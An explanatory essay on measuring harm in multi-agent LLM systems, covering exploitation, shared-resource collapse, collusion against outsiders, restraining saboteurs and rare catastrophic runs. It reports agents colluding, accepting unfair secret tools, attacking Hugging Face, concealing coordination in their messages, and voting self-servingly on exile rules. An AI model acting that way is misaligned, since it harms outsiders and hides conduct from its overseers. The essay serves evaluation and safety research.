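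Measuring losses requires a baseline. This could be the scores before the agents started work or the scores a simpler system would have produced. The choice matters if conditions were already changing. If a hospital's waiting times would have doubled without the agents, a rise of 10% may be a benefit.

### Exploitation of one agent

A low minimum can be a sign of exploitation, but it can also come from bad luck or a poor allotment. The evaluator therefore needs to know which agent is worst off, whether it is the same agent in most runs, and whether others gain from its position.

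Hammond and colleagues describe one likely cause, agentic inequality. People with more capable agents, or more of them, may be able to out-negotiate or exploit people with weaker ones. Total welfare can rise even when this happens. Suppose two weak agents that trade with each other get 6 points each, while a weak agent that trades with a strong one gets 3 and the strong agent gets 11. Replacing one of the two weak agents with a strong one raises the total from 12 to 14 but lowers the minimum from 6 to 3.

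The evaluator can then swap the agents' roles. If the weak agent gets 3 points both as a buyer and as a seller, its disadvantage probably comes from its ability. If it gets 3 as a buyer and 6 as a seller, the rules may put buyers at a disadvantage. These problems would need different remedies, but the evaluator can't distinguish them from the minimum alone.

The minimum can miss exploitation, because the victim is not always the lowest-scoring agent. If the third agent exploits the second and scores go from (2, 8, 10) to (2, 5, 14), the minimum stays at 2 and the total rises from 20 to 21. Recording each agent's change in score would show the second agent's loss.

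### Collapse of a shared resource

Both measures can favour overuse if the evaluation ends too early. In GovSim's fishery, a society whose agents each take 20 tons in the first month collapses its lake, but at the end of that month it still ranks above a society whose agents each take the sustainable 10. After a full year, it ranks far below the other society on both measures.

Equality scores do not reveal the problem either. In the experiments by Piatti and colleagues, agents running on Llama-3-70B never sustained a resource beyond the first month, yet their equality scores averaged 90.7 out of 100.

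An evaluator who wants to know whether a resource will last should measure how long it survives and how much of it remains. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* bases three-quarters of its combined score on survival time, survival rate and over-usage. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) reports physical outcomes directly and compares scarcity with abundance. That comparison is useful because a resource that survives under abundance may have survived only because demand was low.

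*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) measures survival time until the resource collapses or the first agent starves, whichever comes first. This prevents a society from scoring well by letting its poorest member die. But a society that loses one agent in the third month gets the same survival time as one that loses the whole resource that month, so the evaluator should also report which event ended the run.

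The length of the test matters too. In *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025), groups of language-model agents exhausted a shared supply of apples before 250 steps, while human groups usually sustained theirs. Only humans were tested over 1,000 steps, with apples that grew back more slowly, and they still sustained the supply under almost all conditions.

Survival is also an incomplete measure because agents can preserve a lake perfectly by never fishing. Total catch shows whether they are using the resource, and the minimum catch shows whether every agent is getting some of it.

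### Colluding agents and outsiders

Collusion can improve both measures for the agents while making other people worse off. Suppose two software agents set prices for two sellers, and three buyers have no agents of their own. The sellers first compete and then agree to charge more. Some sales no longer take place, so the buyers lose more than the sellers gain:

| | Sellers | Buyers | Minimum, sellers only | Total, sellers only | Minimum, everyone | Total, everyone |
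|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | (6, 6) | (5, 7, 9) | 6 | 12 | 5 | 33 |
| Collusion | (9, 9) | (2, 4, 6) | 9 | 18 | 2 | 30 |

If the outcome vector includes only the sellers, collusion is a Pareto improvement, so no measure that rewards Pareto improvements could penalize it. Collusion lowers both the minimum and the total once the buyers are included.

Adding the outsiders does not always work this well. If each buyer loses only 2 points, collusion moves 6 points from buyers to sellers and the total stays at 33, though the minimum still falls from 5 to 3. If the buyers start richer, with 12, 14 and 16 points, and lose 3 points each, the total falls from 54 to 51. But the minimum rises from 6 to 9, because the sellers were the worst off under competition.

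The most reliable approach is to report outsiders' outcomes separately and compare them with what they would have been without the coordination. In the three examples, this comparison shows that the buyers lose a total of 9, 6 and 9 points, respectively.

Hammond and colleagues describe German petrol stations that adopted pricing algorithms from 2017. Adoption raised the stations' margins over wholesale prices by 28% where two stations competed and by 9% across all markets with competition. An evaluator who recorded only the stations' profits would have judged the algorithms a success, although drivers paid for the higher margins.

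METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents under test attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents' own scores would not have shown the harm to Hugging Face.

Tests for collusion increasingly measure more than whether agents succeed at their tasks. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) offers agents secret tools that benefit some participants at others' expense, tells them the tools are unfair, and measures how often they accept. It also offers fair tools as a control, which helps distinguish willingness to collude from a tendency to accept any tool. *Colosseum* (2026) measures regret, which is roughly how far an outcome falls short of the best one available.

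Reading the agents' messages is not a substitute for recording outcomes. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one environment, agents mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes.

Outsiders are often hard to score because they may be numerous, unknown or affected only later. If an evaluator cannot score them, counting harmful events is better than leaving outsiders out. The evaluator could count, for example, the outside systems that agents accessed without permission or the customers who paid more than the competitive price. The count covers only the kinds of harm that the evaluator thought to look for.

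### The restrained saboteur

So far, a low minimum has been a warning sign. It can also mean that a society has dealt correctly with a harmful member. Consider five agents that share a resource, one of which deliberately damages it. The others can leave the saboteur alone or limit what it may do:

| Treatment | Other four agents | Saboteur | Minimum, all five | Total, all five | Minimum, other four |
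|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restraint | 4 each | 12 | 4 | 28 | 4 |
| Restraint | 10 each | 2 | 2 | 42 | 10 |

Maximin ranks no restraint higher because a restrained saboteur would be the worst-off agent. The total ranks restraint higher, which is the more sensible result here. But if the unrestrained saboteur got 40 points instead of 12, the total without restraint would be 56, so both measures would rank no restraint higher.

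Piatti and colleagues tested a milder version of this problem. They added a newcomer to a group of four GPT-4o agents and told it to maximise its own profit without regard for the others. The share of runs in which the resource survived fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and agents' average gain fell from 66.0 to 34.8. In one successful run, the newcomer took a large amount at first, then reduced its catch after the others talked to it. If the group had instead limited the newcomer's catch by force, the limit could have helped save the resource while leaving the newcomer with a low score.

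One solution is to leave the saboteur out of the minimum. In the table, restraint then raises the minimum from 4 to 10. But leaving the saboteur out completely would hide needlessly harsh treatment. Suppose a lighter restraint gives the saboteur 5 points and the others 9 each. Maximin over all five agents ranks this above both options in the table, and total welfare is only 1 point lower than under the stricter restraint. An evaluator who ignores the saboteur would still choose the stricter restraint. Reporting the saboteur's score separately, perhaps with its own floor, avoids this problem.

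Another solution is to measure outcomes only for the people affected. If a saboteur is software that represents nobody, its low score may not matter. But an attacker can take over an agent that acts for an innocent person. Even if shutting the agent down is right, that person's outcome should stay in the vector.

Exclusion is easy to abuse. An evaluator, or the agents themselves, could call the poorest member of society C = (1, 25, 25, 25) a saboteur and raise the minimum from 1 to 25 without helping anyone. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* shows how much an outcome measure can miss when it does not count exclusion as a loss. In its hardest condition, the lake eventually yields only 28 units per round, while the five agents need 35. A run succeeds if it lasts all twelve rounds and no agent starves. Exiled members do not count as starved, although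 the study tracks removals separately.

Two changes to the setting each produced 11 successes in 40 runs:

| Change | Successes | How the group succeeded | Average survivors, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended reasoning before decisions | 11 of 40 | Membership fell in all 11 | 0.82 |
| A treasury of 100 units at the start | 11 of 40 | All five members remained in 10 | 1.40 |

The headline success rate is 27.5% in both cases, but groups shrank in one and nearly always stayed whole in the other. The difference would be clear if the evaluator kept exiled agents in the outcome vector, as with agents that die.

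The same study gives reason to doubt that agents will exclude others impartially. Agents sometimes proposed general rules for removal without knowing whom the rules would affect. The model Qwen 3.5 122B voted for its own proposal 85% of the time when a preview showed that the rule would remove another agent, but only 3% of the time when it would remove Qwen's own agent. The form of the ballot also affected the vote. In a controlled test, the same exile law passed 8% of the time when the preview named the agent it would remove immediately, and 55% when removal would come later.

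An evaluator can limit abuse of exclusions by defining sabotage before the runs, based on what an agent does rather than how it scores. For example, sabotage could mean taking more than an agreed limit after a warning. Someone other than the agents should decide whether a case meets the definition, and the evaluator should publish the minimum with and without the excluded agents. If a society ranks higher only after exclusion, readers can judge whether the exclusions were justified.

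### The worst agent and the worst run

Maximin protects the worst-off agent within each run, but averaging the minimum experience across runs gives no special weight to the worst run. A society that treats its agents well in nearly every run can therefore score well even if it fails disastrously in one run out of a thousand.

Compare three societies of four agents:

| Society | 999 runs in 1,000 | Remaining run | Average minimum | Average total | Minimum, worst 0.1% of runs | Total, worst 0.1% of runs |
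|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | (9, 9, 9, 9) | (9, 9, 9, 9) | 9 | 36 | 9 | 36 |
| Brittle | (10, 10, 10, 10) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 9.99 | 39.96 | 0 | 0 |
| Uneven | (2, 14, 14, 14) | (2, 14, 14, 14) | 2 | 44 | 2 | 44 |

The brittle society ranks above the steady one on both average measures, although all its agents end with nothing in one run out of 1,000. The uneven society always leaves one agent badly off but never has a disastrous run. Someone worried about unfair treatment would object mainly to the uneven society, and someone worried about catastrophe to the brittle one. Cousins similarly notes that fairness and robustness are deeply related but not the same.

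The last two columns use conditional value at risk, a common measure in finance that is also called expected shortfall. The evaluator sorts the runs from worst to best and averages the results of a chosen fraction at the bottom. This is the same calculation as the average of the worst-off fraction of agents, but over runs. The evaluator can calculate it for the minimum, the total or any other result of a run.

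The fraction of worst runs being averaged has to be small enough for a rare disaster to affect the ranking. Over the worst 1% of runs, the brittle society's minimum averages (0 + 9 × 10) / 10 = 9, the same as the steady society's. Over the worst 5%, it averages 9.8, so the brittle society ranks higher again. A percentile can miss the disaster completely. The brittle society's minimum at the 1st percentile is 10, because fewer than 1% of its runs fail.

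Rare failures also take many runs to detect. The evaluator would need about 3,000 runs of the brittle society for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and many more to estimate the failure rate well. If an operator then deployed the society 1,000 times, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63%.

Longer runs increase the danger in the same way. *Theory of Scene* (2026) extended GovSim from 12 rounds to 120. In ordinary rounds, agents took almost exactly half of the resource, which was the amount they could sustainably harvest. Collapse came in a single round, when they divided up the whole resource instead of half. If the chance of such a mistake were 1% per round, the resource would survive 12 rounds about 89% of the time but 120 rounds only about 30%. The average harvest per round would give little warning, since nearly every round looks safe.

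When disasters are too rare to observe, the evaluator can test the society under deliberate stress, for example by starting with a depleted lake or adding a greedy agent. These tests can show how a society fails and how bad the result is, but not how often it would fail in normal use, so the evaluator should not average their results with those from ordinary runs.

### Questions, populations and measures

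| Safety question | Whose outcomes to record | Measure | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did anyone suffer severe harm? | Everyone affected, including bystanders | Minimum and number below a threshold | Moderate losses above the threshold |
| How much damage was there overall? | Everyone affected | Sum of losses from a baseline | Who bears the losses |
| Is one agent being exploited? | Agents or their owners, with roles identified | Minimum and identity of the worst-off | Victims who are not the poorest |
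| Will a shared resource last? | The resource and every starting member | Survival time and remaining stock | Unequal shares, or a resource that nobody uses |
| Are agents colluding against others? | Outsiders, separately from the agents | Outsiders' losses compared with no coordination | Outsiders whom the evaluator did not identify |
| Is restraint of a saboteur working? | The other agents and affected people, with the saboteur reported separately | Minimum with and without the saboteur | Wrongful exclusion, if the definition of sabotage is poor |
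| How bad are the rare failures? | Everyone affected, in every run | Conditional value at risk across runs | Failures too rare to appear in the test |
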